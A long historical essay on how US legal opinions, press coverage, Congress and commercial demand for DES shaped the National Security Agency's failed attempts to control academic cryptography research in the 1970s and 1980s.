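In December 1980 the State Department proposed a fuller revision of ITAR's provisions on technical data and asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the revision was constitutional. For most data, the draft treated a disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the speaker knew or had reason to know that the data would leave the country. It exempted published information and general mathematics with no expected direct use in weapons. It did not add the court review that Harmon had asked for. Olson therefore had to decide whether the narrower coverage alone made the rules constitutional.

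His opinion of 1 July 1981 sorted cases by the speaker's relationship with the foreign user:

- Help under an agreement. The government may require a licence when an American firm arranges to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology, as in *Edler*.
- Sales promotion. A licence is probably constitutional when someone discloses technical data to sell arms or arms technology. Courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and the public loses little if it has to wait for a sales brochure. Olson added that charging a fee does not turn information into advertising, since most authors are paid.
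- Disclosure by someone with no connection to a foreign enterprise. In general the government may not require a licence, even if the speaker has reason to know that a listener may take the data abroad and use it to make weapons.

Olson illustrated the last case with "a technical lecturer at a university" and with an engineer who talks about theory at home with foreign friends. In cryptography, a comparable case would be a professor who describes an unpublished cipher to a class that includes a French student. The professor may well realise that the student could go home and explain it to a company that makes cipher machines. Under the draft, having reason to know this would be enough to make the lecture an export.

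But the professor has not agreed to help the company and may not even know which company it is. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government could punish a speaker for encouraging lawless acts only if the speaker intended them to happen imminently and they were likely to happen. A lecture on ciphers is much further from any harmful act than that kind of speech. Olson concluded that speech does not lose protection just because other people might use it dangerously "at remote times and places". If the professor signed a consulting contract with the French company, *Edler* would apply and the government could require a licence for the same explanation.

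Olson did allow for special circumstances, such as passing important military information to an adversary for current use against the United States. This exception would not have helped the NSA much, because the damage the agency feared most, from foreign governments improving their ciphers, would happen slowly and through the decisions of people the author had never met. A paper showing how to break a cipher that American forces were using would have given the government a stronger case.

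The draft thus had some constitutional uses and some unconstitutional ones, so it risked being overbroad. Normally a court asks only whether the government may apply a law to the person in front of it. But if a law restricts a substantial amount of protected speech, a court may refuse to enforce it against anyone, even people whose conduct a narrower law could have regulated, because people who are entitled to speak may keep quiet rather than risk a trial. A court can avoid this result by reading the law narrowly, as the judges did in *Edler*, but Olson warned that there was no guarantee the next court would do the same. He advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself.

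### The Commerce Department's version

Four weeks later Olson reviewed a similar draft from the Commerce Department and was more critical. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covered goods with civil as well as military uses, so they affected a much larger share of ordinary research. Under the draft, scientists could share basic research results and release data at open conferences without individual approval, but they generally needed a licence for applied research. Teachers could teach freely only if their classes did not include applied research or development.

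In the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), Olson wrote that courts would not uphold a rule requiring a professor to get a licence before telling foreign students information that might help overhaul certain computer chips. He noted that courts had never given scientific and technical material less than full First Amendment protection, and that Americans have a right to communicate even with citizens of hostile countries. He concluded that a court would probably strike down the draft revisions for overbreadth because their unconstitutional uses so outnumbered the constitutional ones.

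He also found the draft vague. The distinction between basic and applied research seemed too fine to determine who needed a licence. A speaker "exported" data by releasing it knowing it would go abroad, but the draft did not say how certain the speaker had to be. Someone had informally told Olson's office that knowing foreigners were in the audience might be enough.

Cryptography came under ITAR, so this opinion had little direct effect on the NSA. It matters because Olson went further than before in describing what the government could do instead. One possibility was to punish people after publication if they intended to harm national security or knew that they probably would. Such a law could cover a much wider range of conduct than a licensing system. Researchers who were unsure could voluntarily ask the government for advice before publishing. The other possibility was to keep licensing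 but confine it to disclosures very likely to cause grave harm, such as giving an adversary data with direct military uses.

### The 1984 revision of ITAR

The State Department took three more years to produce another draft. Its lawyers sent it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in June 1984, and Simms replied on 5 July. In *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), he called the draft an improvement but found that it still covered some protected speech.

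The new draft broadened the definition of an export to include any disclosure of technical data to a foreign person, whether or not the speaker expected the data to leave the country. Speakers therefore had to rely on the exemptions. One exemption let universities share unclassified data with their own foreign employees, provided the employees worked full time, lived permanently in the United States and did not come from a prohibited country such as the Soviet Union. The university also had to tell them in writing not to pass the data to other foreigners without official consent. Simms pointed out that this exemption did not cover disclosures to a part-time employee, a visitor at a seminar, a student or a friend.

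The lecturer with a French student in the class had therefore gained surprisingly little from the various attempts at reform:

| Version of ITAR | Did the lecturer need a licence to explain an unpublished cipher? |
|---|---|
| Rules in force in 1978 | Yes. Disclosing technical data to a foreigner in the United States was an export. |
| State Department newsletter, February 1980 | Yes, if the cipher claimed an advanced use. No, if the lecture was basic theory. |
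| Draft of December 1980 | Yes, if the lecturer had reason to know the information would go abroad, and in every case if it concerned "significant military equipment". General mathematics was exempt. |
| Draft of 1984 | Yes, unless the information was only general mathematics. The exemption for university employees did not cover students. |

Journal authors were in a better position because the 1984 draft excluded information in the "public domain" from the definition of technical data. This meant published information available to the public at newsstands, bookstores and public libraries, by unrestricted subscription, or through certain mailing privileges. The State Department kept the exclusion in the final revision, issued in December 1984.

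The earlier rules already exempted the kinds of publication that the exclusion covered, and Simms did not regard the move from an exemption to the definition as a change in substance. The exclusion also kept a circularity that a Commerce Department contractor had noticed in 1980. Published information was free of the export controls, but an official could still argue that the first act of publishing was itself an unlicensed export. The 1980 newsletter had disavowed that reading for publication inside the United States. Together, the newsletter and the exclusion made it hard for the government to use ITAR against an article that had appeared in print. Simms went further, writing that he could not conceive of circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain.

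Simms considered one other argument for the rules. Courts had read the arms export law to require proof that a defendant knew of the legal duty and deliberately violated it, which might protect most academics from conviction. He was not sure this would be enough, and he repeated Olson's advice that the State Department narrow the text. By then the Justice Department had been raising the same basic objection for six years, under presidents of both parties.

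### Whether the opinions restrained officials

The 1978 opinion did not settle the matter within the government. Inman told a House subcommittee that the general counsels of both the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it. Press treated the opinion as confidential advice, and the Justice Department did not publish it either. It became public only in 1980, when the subcommittee released it with its hearings. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the academics on the Public Cryptography Study Group still had no copies in mid-September 1980, although Pierce reports that the NSA made them aware of it during their meetings.

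The opinion also explains some of the agency's retreats better than others. The Patent Office withdrew the secrecy order against Davida five weeks after the opinion, but newspaper coverage and Inman's own review of the case are more likely explanations. Harmon had written about ITAR, while the order rested on the Invention Secrecy Act. Officials seem to have regarded the patent question as separate. When Inman asked an interagency committee how cryptographic patents related to the First Amendment, its members decided that the Justice Department should study the question.

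Inman's later proposals are better evidence of legal influence. In his speech of January 1979 he listed conditions that any new restriction on publishing would have to meet "for both policy and legal reasons". The restriction should apply only to a central core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government should carry the burden of proof, get approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets, and compensate anyone who lost money. Clear criteria and a government duty to go to court were the two changes that Harmon had said might make a licensing system constitutional.

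The match shows that Inman, as head of the NSA, accepted legal limits on new controls well before the agency stopped seeking those controls. He may not have read Harmon's opinion, since any competent lawyer could have found the same requirements in *Freedman*. Inman's staff later offered the study group a choice between compulsory review before publication and criminal penalties afterwards, and both options included some form of judicial review.

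The NSA's position on the existing rules is harder to establish. It told the study group that ITAR authorised prior restraint. But the minutes of the group's May 1980 meeting, as summarised by the House committee, list ITAR among the laws the NSA considered insufficient, because it did not apply to scholarly papers "unrelated to specific hardware". The two positions may be compatible, since many cryptography papers did relate to specific hardware. Still, the minutes suggest the NSA did not expect ITAR to give it the general control over research that it wanted.

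The NSA could not prosecute anyone, so the disagreement among government lawyers matters less than it might seem. A criminal case under ITAR would have needed the Justice Department, whose lawyers had written that the rule was unconstitutional as applied to private cryptographic ideas. Once the House had published that opinion, a defendant could have quoted it in court. The opinion was not binding, and a different attorney general might have ignored it. But the department would then have been bringing a difficult case against a professor under a rule its lawyers had repeatedly asked the State Department to rewrite.

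Losing such a case could also have damaged the export controls that the NSA wanted to keep. If a court had struck down ITAR's technical data provisions as overbroad, companies might have been free to send cipher machine designs abroad until the State Department wrote new rules, though the licensing requirement for the machines themselves would probably have survived. No official is known to have given this as a reason for leaving academics alone, but it would have been a sensible one. It also connects the legal explanation with the export explanation, because an agency that valued its control over equipment had good reason not to let a court test the weakest part of the same rules.

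The Justice Department's opinions did not stop officials from making threats, which they could do without going to court. In the spring of 1982, The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice warned scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily. Pierce records that in August 1982, a year after Olson's two opinions, the State, Commerce and Defense Departments used the threat of ITAR penalties to force the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. The constitutional arguments that protected cryptographers applied just as well to optical engineers, so doubts at the Justice Department cannot fully explain why cryptographers kept publishing while optical engineers withdrew papers.

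No court settled the question for academic papers in these years. It was not until December 1996, in *Bernstein v. U.S.*, that a federal court held that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. Researchers and officials had to guess how judges would rule, and the Supreme Court's decisions in the years before had not all favoured the researchers. Pierce thought the justices had become more willing since the Pentagon Papers case to accept national security as a reason for restricting speech.

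The opinions also left Congress room to pass a narrower law. In the Pentagon Papers case, two of the justices who voted for the newspapers had indicated that they might accept a prior restraint if Congress expressly authorised it within proper limits and publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Congress had not expressly authorised ITAR's restraints on cryptographic papers. The 1954 arms export law mentioned technical data, but its 1976 replacement did not, and neither law mentioned cryptography. The Atomic Energy Act did give explicit authority over nuclear weapons information, and in 1979, less than a year after Harmon's opinion, the Justice Department used it to obtain an order against *The Progressive* magazine.

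Pierce proposed a similar but more limited law for cryptography, with a short review before publication and the procedural protections that ITAR lacked. Inman's conditions of 1979 were broadly similar. Legal doubt is therefore a much better explanation for officials' reluctance to enforce ITAR against professors than for their failure to obtain a law to replace it.

The House committee singled out one bill on the subject in 1980, and it was broad. H.R. 7331, introduced that May, would have let the Secretary of Defense forbid Americans to publish information about any item on the munitions list, including cryptographic devices, to rule out any unauthorised export. The Secretary would have had to consult two other departments first, and the information would have stayed secret unless the Secretary decided that withholding it was against the national interest. The text the committee quoted did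 not require the government to go to court. The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, which asked the State, Defense and Energy Departments for comments in June. None had replied by September, and the bill never became law.

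## What Congress and the press changed

The national press was already following the Stanford group by the time of the Cornell symposium in October 1977, so its coverage could have influenced every stage of the NSA's retreat. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion came too late to do that. Coverage probably shortened the secrecy order on George Davida's device, and it drew the agency into arguing its case in public. It achieved much less in disputes that were not about the freedom to publish, and NSA officials could still get papers withdrawn by asking privately.

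### Distrust after Watergate

Reporters and members of Congress had recent reasons to doubt what intelligence officials told them. President Nixon resigned in 1974 over Watergate, a scandal involving political spying and a White House cover-up. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies, and a House subcommittee held hearings on the interception of telegrams. According to a later summary by the House Committee on Government Operations, RCA and ITT had let the NSA and its Army predecessor see their customers' messages for 30 years. The two companies handled about 70 percent of the country's international telegrams and similar traffic. The NSA had only recently lost this access when it sought to review Americans' research.

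The same distrust helped create a need for civilian encryption. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) traces DES partly to the movement behind the Privacy Act of 1974, which was meant to keep the government's files on citizens confidential.

The House committee also cited an episode from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case to show why official warnings needed checking. Government lawyers had offered an appeals court judge an example of harm so serious that they would show it only in his chambers. It was a decoded North Vietnamese naval order that the NSA's director had supplied. George Wilson, a *Washington Post* reporter, thought he had read it before, and he found the text in a volume of 1968 Senate hearings that the government had printed.

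### Coverage in *Science* and the *New York Times*

Much of the early reporting appeared in the news pages of *Science*, a weekly journal that researchers in every field read. Gina Kolata's article on the NSA's connection with computer encryption came out on 29 July 1977. Cryptolog, the agency's in-house journal, complained that Kolata's "outpourings" had added to the confusion. Kolata and Deborah Shapley then discovered that Joseph Meyer, the IEEE member who had written an odd letter, worked for the NSA, and the letter became a story about government pressure on scientists. The *New York Times* also covered it, and Inman described the result to Corrigan-Gibbs as "a huge media uproar".

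Hellman recalled in 2004 that "with the freedom of publication issue, the press was all on our side", and mentioned editorials in the *New York Times* and helpful coverage in *Science*. Corrigan-Gibbs adds that journalists found it easier to sympathise with eccentric academics than with a secretive agency. On this account, NSA officials saw that the public would not support suppressing research, so they tried to influence grants and technical standards instead.

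The dates do not fit this account very well. NSA officials asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) about its cryptography grants in April 1977, before the *Science* stories, and had pressed IBM for a shorter DES key even earlier. Bad publicity may have made grants and standards more attractive to the NSA, but the agency was already working on both.

Hellman was also a biased observer of the coverage. He later admitted that during the fight he had stopped asking what was right and had told himself "you've got a tiger by the tail" and that he would never have more influence on society. Not every newspaper was hostile to the agency. In June 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* presented voluntary review as a dilemma. Accepting it would amount to prior restraint, but refusing might bring harsher laws and possibly do some harm to national security.

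Publicity did get the NSA to talk to the press. In October 1978 Inman gave Shapley the first press interview by any director of the agency, after four incidents in which its staff had tried, or seemed to try, to restrict unclassified work. He said he wanted to find a middle ground between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom", and complained that the agency had received a "bum rap" over secrecy orders. But he also argued for more power, and Shapley reported that the NSA would like authority like the government's over atomic energy research.

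In May 1980, Kolata attended a meeting of the Public Cryptography Study Group as an authorised observer. The members voted 7 to 1 at that meeting to consider a system of prior restraint. *Science* ran a story about prior restraints on cryptography the following month, and the group continued its work.

### The Davida, Nicolai and Adleman cases

Davida's case is the best evidence that publicity changed a decision. When the secrecy order arrived, the university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the head of the NSF for help. Before he received an answer, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and the *New York Times* picked it up. Within days the story had run across the United States and attracted reporters from Canada and Britain. The Patent Office withdrew the order eight weeks after issuing it.

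Inman told Shapley that he learned of the case from the press coverage and then had a committee of senior staff start reviewing such requests. The committee decided that the order was unwarranted because the material had already appeared in the open literature. The coverage therefore seems to have prompted the review, and the earlier publication gave Inman a reason to back down. Press coverage might have achieved less for an invention not yet described in print.

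Inman also said that staff had reviewed Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler under the new procedure, but the NSA obtained the order on that device at about the same time as Davida's. This makes his account less certain, because either the procedure was older than he suggested or he had confused the sequence of events.

Nicolai sought publicity more deliberately than Davida did. He accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. Wallerstein notes that the protests in both cases were widely reported. Inman complained to Congress that he had heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicity representative on the same day. He thought the order had helped them sell the device, since buyers would assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, nearly six months after issuing it.

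The Davida controversy also led indirectly to the voluntary review scheme. Concern about the order, together with Inman's call for a dialogue, prompted the American Council on Education to hold the May 1979 meeting where participants proposed the study group. Baum became the group's first chairman.

Leonard Adleman's dispute with the NSF in 1980 had a more mixed result. On 14 August an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say the foundation would not pay for parts of his research, explaining only that this was an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to offer NSA money. Adleman did not want it, because he feared the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. Kolata reported the dispute in *Science*, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page.

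In November the acting head of the NSF wrote to *Science* and *Nature* that the foundation would continue to support cryptography. It approved Adleman's proposal in December, so he did not have to take the NSA's money. Publicity had probably helped decide which agency funded him, but the NSF still required security review before publication as a condition of the grant.

### Papers withdrawn without publicity

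In March 1980 Cipher Deavours, a founder and editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee that the NSA had kept three articles out of the journal in its first three years:

- Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an accepted paper on breaking the M-209, an obsolete cipher machine, apparently after a visit from NSA staff.
- Scientists at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, withdrew an offer to submit a paper on prime numbers used in the MIT public-key system. According to Deavours, someone had put pressure on their superiors.
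- Deavours had written a 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He sent it to the NSA and asked for a reply within about two weeks. Some three months later an official asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us".

This is one editor's account, and he knew of the first two cases only secondhand. If it is right, the NSA stopped papers during the same years that newspapers were attacking it for trying to. Davida and Adleman fought in public, but these authors or their employers gave in before the disputes became news. Deavours said he was willing to hold back the Enigma paper but "wanted a decent reason".

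### Why publicity did not lengthen the DES key

Diffie and Hellman also campaigned publicly for a stronger DES, but the campaign failed. One difficulty was that experts disagreed about what it would take to build a machine that could try every key. At a government workshop in August 1976, most participants thought such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to run through the keys. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. A reporter could not easily tell readers who was right. The claim that professors should be free to publish their own work was easier to explain because it didn't depend on technical estimates.

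The researchers could publish without anyone's help, so hostile coverage only had to make officials reluctant to stop them. But to get a longer key, they had to persuade the National Bureau of Standards to change a design that IBM and the NSA had already accepted. The government was able to ignore the criticism and issue the standard without lengthening the key.

### The Senate committee's findings

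The stories about Meyer and DES prompted the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, to begin a classified study in late 1977. Its staff interviewed scientists and officials from the NSA, the NSF, IBM and other organisations, and reviewed more than 200 pages of documents. The committee gave the IEEE its unclassified summary on 13 April 1978.

In its summary, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence mostly cleared the NSA. It found that the agency had not pressed the NSF to withhold grants and that there had been no "direct or indirect" government harassment of scientists in computer security. It also rejected a rumour that a university had taken material off its library shelves under NSA pressure. It found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient for DES but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the committee consulted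 thought the cipher would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

The committee accepted part of the researchers' complaint. It said that the uncertainty created by vague federal rules did not help creative scholarly work, and it asked the appropriate committees of Congress to clarify the government's role. Davida received his secrecy order eight days after the IEEE received the summary.

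Newspaper reports had led Congress to investigate, but the first result was a study that Inman could quote in the agency's defence, as he did in his January 1979 speech. The study was little use to an official who wanted controls on publishing, though, because the committee did not recommend any.

### The House committee's findings

The House inquiry was more critical. A subcommittee under Richardson Preyer spent nine months on it and held three days of hearings in 1980, and the full committee adopted its report that December. The inquiry had obtained the NSF's files, which showed what NSA officials had been claiming in private.

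In June 1975 a researcher who had an NSF grant and worked with the NSA told an NSF official, Fred Weingarten, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten stopped making new grants in the field until the foundation's lawyers replied six days later that they could find no law restricting such funding to the NSA. During their visit to the NSF in April 1977, Boak and his colleague suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. When Weingarten said he had already checked, they dropped the claim but remarked that they would have to get a law passed. Three weeks later one of them thanked the NSF in writing for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. Weingarten's superior recorded that he had not agreed to this.

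The House Committee on Government Operations concluded from this record that no law, policy or regulation supported the NSA's claims of "dominion" over research in public cryptography. It also found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were "born classified", as information about nuclear weapons was. It did not try to determine whether the exaggerated claims were agency policy or came from individual employees.

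The finding left the NSA's powers intact but made bluffing harder, since an NSF official or a university lawyer could now check whether the agency had the authority it claimed. It also contradicted the spirit of the Senate committee's conclusion that the NSA had not stopped the NSF from funding research. The House committee had examined a different question, which was what NSA officials said they were entitled to do.

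The House committee addressed all its recommendations on cryptography to the executive branch. It wanted the State Department to rewrite ITAR and explain why DES, a civilian standard, was on a list of munitions. It told the NSF to reject any NSA involvement in its cryptography programmes on national security grounds, and it told the NSA to stop acting as though "the less published in public cryptography, the better". These recommendations had little immediate effect. DES stayed under the arms export rules, and the NSF attached the review condition to Adleman's grant a week after the committee adopted its report.

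Congress had also asked the Commerce Department in 1977 to study whether published technical information was reaching restricted countries. The department reported early in 1980 that about 1.5 million scientific and technical reports had appeared in the United States in 1978. It advised against even monitoring them after publication, because this would cost a great deal, discourage researchers and achieve little. It acknowledged that review before publication would work better, but said this would raise serious First Amendment questions and harm research. By the end of 1980, when the House committee adopted its report, both a congressional committee and a government department had formally opposed broad control of scientific publishing.

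### Why the NSA gave up most of its secrecy orders

Inman told the House subcommittee that the NSA had rescinded 62 secrecy orders in one recent year. Seven were still in force, so the agency must previously have had at least 69 and rescinded about nine out of ten of them.

A change in the law accounts for part of this. Secrecy orders normally lapse after a year unless an agency renews them, but a state of emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 had kept them in force without review. Congress ended that arrangement with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Agencies had to renew each old order by March 1979 or lose it. Inman said the NSA had begun its review before the Act took effect.

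Other agencies faced the same deadline but cut their secrecy orders by far less. The total for the whole government fell roughly 15 percent, from 4,109 at the start of 1978 to about 3,500 in 1980. The NSA's much larger cut suggests that it had its own reasons. One plausible reason is embarrassment over Davida and Nicolai. Another is that many of its orders covered old equipment that no longer needed protecting.

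The figures are a poor measure of how much cryptography the government kept secret, because it kept its most important inventions out of the patent system and told nobody about them. The Patent Office also continued to impose a secrecy order whenever the NSA asked for one, and the House Committee on Government Operations thought the office deferred too much to the agency.

### PD-24 and the Commerce Department

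On 16 November 1977, President Carter signed Presidential Directive 24 (PD-24), which divided the job of protecting communications between two departments. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, remained responsible for classified information and for unclassified information related to national security. The Commerce Department took over other unclassified government information and dealings with the private sector, and assigned the work to its telecommunications agency, NTIA.

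Researchers and companies therefore had a second agency to talk to, one with an interest in wider use of encryption. NTIA planned to study how tight restrictions, no change in policy, and no restrictions would each affect private research and equipment sales. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, supported Commerce. NSA officials fought Commerce's claims for the rest of Carter's term, and the White House had not settled the dispute when Carter lost the 1980 election.

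PD-24 made it harder for the NSA to speak for the whole government on cryptography. But the NSA already had no control over academic papers, and the directive did not give Commerce any.

### Inman's allies in the House

Inman found support in Congress as well as criticism. At the March 1980 hearing, he told Preyer's subcommittee that neither it nor his critics on the panel could see the evidence that publication did harm. He suggested asking Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, whose members had seen documented cases. Inman disliked a draft of the subcommittee's report and complained to Boland, who then told Brooks that future inquiries touching on intelligence should be coordinated with the Intelligence Committee in advance.

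The report came out anyway, with its criticisms of the NSA. Boland's support could make another investigation harder, but it did not get Inman the new powers he wanted. With Congress divided, no law was likely to pass in either direction. This favored the researchers, who could keep publishing unless a new law gave the NSA the power to stop them.

### The Reagan years as a test

If researchers had owed their freedom mainly to distrust after Watergate and to Carter's policies, that freedom should have been at risk once Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. His administration was friendlier to the intelligence agencies and did extend some controls. Carter's executive order on classified information had covered material produced by a government "employee or contractor". Reagan's order of April 1982 added licensees and grantees. A professor with a federal grant now had to protect any results that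 he or she believed should be classified, though the order left that first judgement to the professor.

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA was also not entirely satisfied with voluntary review. Journals received papers at the same time as the NSA, so officials worried that a "blockbuster" might be published before they could act. They expected this danger to grow as more researchers entered the field.

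In September 1984 Reagan replaced PD-24 with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It put the Defense Department in charge of protecting sensitive government information, including some that was unclassified, on computers and communications networks, and made the NSA's director the manager of the programme. The NSA recovered most of the authority it had lost to the Commerce Department in 1977.

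NSDD-145 did not give the NSA control over publication, because Commerce had never been given that control. The directive dealt with the government's own systems and the standards for protecting them. A President could tell federal agencies which equipment to use, but would have needed a law to make a professor with no grant or security clearance submit a paper for approval. The Reagan administration had the same legal advice on this point as Carter's, and Inman had told Congress in 1980 that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas" without the consent of the people being regulated. The NSA lost its authority over standards for unclassified systems in 1987, when Congress gave that responsibility back to Commerce.

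Fear of bad press does not seem to have held the administration back. In July 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Security, Casey Fires at the Press* reported that CIA director William Casey had threatened the *Washington Post* under a law on communications intelligence, asked for the prosecution of an NBC reporter, and warned two authors about their forthcoming books. Confronting the press directly was likely to produce worse coverage than a dispute with a few mathematicians. But the law Casey used made it a crime to disclose classified information, with up to ten years in prison, and did not cover a cipher that a professor had invented without access to secrets.

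By the end of the decade, the NSA's quiet requests had also become less reliable. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that the agency had asked Xerox to restrict a paper by one of its scientists on fast, inexpensive encryption. John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the request, obtained a copy and sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites.

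## What sales and banking records show about demand

By 1989, when John Gilmore sent out the Xerox paper, several American firms were making money from DES chips, and banks used DES to protect very large payments. Ten years earlier, few customers were buying encryption of any kind. The NSA gave up on compulsory control of papers between 1978 and 1982, before most of this market existed, so sales cannot have forced the decision. A weaker commercial explanation is more plausible, which is that many people expected a market, and this gave researchers a respectable reason for their work.

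### Lloyds, Lucifer and DES

One early customer was Lloyds Bank, which asked IBM in 1971 how to secure the messages that would control its cash dispensers in London. The bank planned to install several hundred machines and, according to Diffie and Landau, worried that a gang would recruit someone inside the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones. At the start of a bank holiday weekend, when the machines were full, the gang would drive from one to the next while the accomplice called each machine and instructed it to pay out all its cash. The gang would get several million pounds, and until Tuesday the bank would probably notice only that some machines had run out of money.

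Horst Feistel, a German-born cryptographer at IBM, developed a cipher called Lucifer, which IBM used in its banking system. Accounts differ on whether the cipher or the customer came first. In one version, Feistel had already designed Lucifer, and IBM had no immediate use for it until Lloyds Bank called. Diffie and Landau date IBM's agreement with Lloyds to the late 1960s and suggest that IBM hired Feistel because of it. In both versions, a bank wanted encryption at least five years before Diffie and Hellman published their paper on public-key cryptography.

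Feistel's earlier career suggests how much a commercial employer could matter. He had built a cipher group for the Air Force in the 1950s, and in the mid-1960s he tried to start another at the Mitre Corporation, a spin-off of an MIT laboratory. He abandoned the plan because of what people at Mitre believed was NSA pressure. IBM, which had customers outside government, let him continue. This may be the clearest case of commercial demand protecting a cryptographer, but it happened about ten years before the dispute over academic papers.

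IBM then formed a group under Walter Tuchman to develop encryption for banking. According to OTA, the office that advised Congress on technology, the National Bureau of Standards received few responses when it asked for ciphers in May 1973, and found none of them suitable. IBM answered a second request in August 1974 with a descendant of Lucifer, which became DES. IBM agreed to let other companies use it royalty-free.

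The bureau was partly trying to create a market for encryption products. *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth, 2001) describes the trade in these products in the early 1970s as new and fragmented, with incompatible designs that discouraged customers. If everyone used one approved cipher, banks could exchange messages even if they had bought their equipment from different suppliers.

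The origin of DES is also a problem for the commercial explanation. Banks got their cipher from an IBM laboratory that worked closely with the NSA, and IBM agreed not to publish some of the design principles. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted Tuchman's explanation that IBM had unknowingly used classified principles and found out only when it sought approval to export the cipher. So companies could get encryption they were willing to use even if professors were not free to publish.

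Companies did not side with the researchers on key length either. Smid and Branstad, who worked for the bureau, describe in *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988) the workshops it held before issuing DES. Manufacturers and likely users accepted that a longer key would have cost little more, but they thought the proposed one would be adequate for 10 to 15 years. There was also concern that a longer key would make the products impossible to export to some markets. The manufacturers mainly wanted a settled standard to justify the cost of building equipment.

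### Forged transfers and the banking standards

Much of what banks needed was authentication, a way to check who had sent a message and whether anyone had changed it. Suppose a bank in Chicago orders a bank in New York to pay $20,000 into a supplier's account. A criminal who controls part of the telephone line changes the amount to $2,000,000 and substitutes his own account number. The order still looks normal, so the New York bank pays it. The two banks may not care who knows about a $20,000 payment, but they need to detect the change.

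The banks can do this with DES if they share a secret key. The Chicago bank divides the order into blocks and encrypts the first one. It combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and continues through the last block, so the final result depends on every digit of the order. It then attaches part of that result to the order as a code. The New York bank repeats the calculation on the order it receives. If the criminal has changed the amount, the codes will almost certainly differ and the bank will refuse to pay.

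The criminal cannot work out the right code for the altered order without the key. If the code is 32 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. He could still record a genuine order and send it again, so each order also needs a date or serial number.

The sums banks transferred justified the trouble of protecting them. According to Smid and Branstad, by 1988 American banks were transferring more than $400 billion a day among themselves, and single transfers of $2 million were common. The Clearing House Interbank Payments System used DES to protect its messages from alteration. It handled 560,000 messages a week worth $1.5 trillion in total, an average of about $2.7 million each.

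An authentication code leaves the message readable, so it does not hinder an eavesdropper. The NSA may therefore have found banks' needs easier to accept than those of other customers, although anyone who owned a DES machine could also use it for secrecy.

The main rules for using DES in banking and government payments came out during the 1980s:

- April 1982: the federal government issued general security requirements for equipment that used DES.
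- 1985: the banking industry issued a standard, which NIST lists as X9.17, for managing the secret keys that banks share with each other.
- October 1986: the Treasury issued a policy on authenticating electronic transfers of funds and securities. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Directive 16-02* later replaced it and relied on X9.9, the banks' own authentication standard. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a textbook, the Treasury's directives required DES authentication for all electronic funds transfers.
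- 1987: an international banking group adopted DES in a standard for authenticating messages.

The NSA accepted voluntary review of papers in April 1982, the same month as the federal equipment requirements and well before the Treasury's policy. Banks then had a good reason to use encryption, but most of the rules that would make it routine came later.

### What customers bought

Recorded exports of cryptographic devices were very small in the late 1970s. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that they were worth $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, though these totals may leave out some simpler devices that the Commerce Department licensed. Almost all the devices were for speech privacy. Hellman and the MIT researchers were mainly concerned with protecting computer data, and hardly any equipment for that purpose seems to have been exported.

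The number of DES designs that the National Bureau of Standards tested is a rough guide to the domestic market. Smid and Branstad counted 31 approved hardware and firmware versions by 1988, or about three a year. At that pace, there would have been roughly a dozen by mid-1981. The NSA's count of more than 400 certified products is much higher, probably because manufacturers could build many products around the same chip. Neither count measures unit sales, and nobody knew how many software versions existed.

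DES equipment was fairly cheap by 1988. A chip cost less than $100, a circuit board for a personal computer less than $1,000, and a separate encryption unit less than $3,000. Public-key cryptography, which academics had invented, took longer to reach customers. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations cited a study's forecast that large-scale sales of public-key hardware were several years away. The known public-key methods were also slower than DES.

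In July 1981, an NSA lecturer teaching trainees about public cryptography told them that an approved technique had been available for several years, but there had been "no rush to acquire equipments in quantity". The lecturer thought that customers might see less danger than the agency had expected, and that the government had been slow to publish the supporting standards. Still, NSA staff generally expected banks to eventually use a good deal of DES equipment for electronic transfers, because fraud in those transfers had already been costly.

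Inman remembered the market similarly. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that apart from governments, the only early buyers of encryption were drug dealers. When good systems later became available, he said, "You had a supply but no demand for it." That claim is too strong for the 1980s as a whole, given banks' use of DES by the end of the decade. It fits Inman's years at the NSA better, and the "explosion" of uses that he blamed for ending voluntary review must have come mostly after them.

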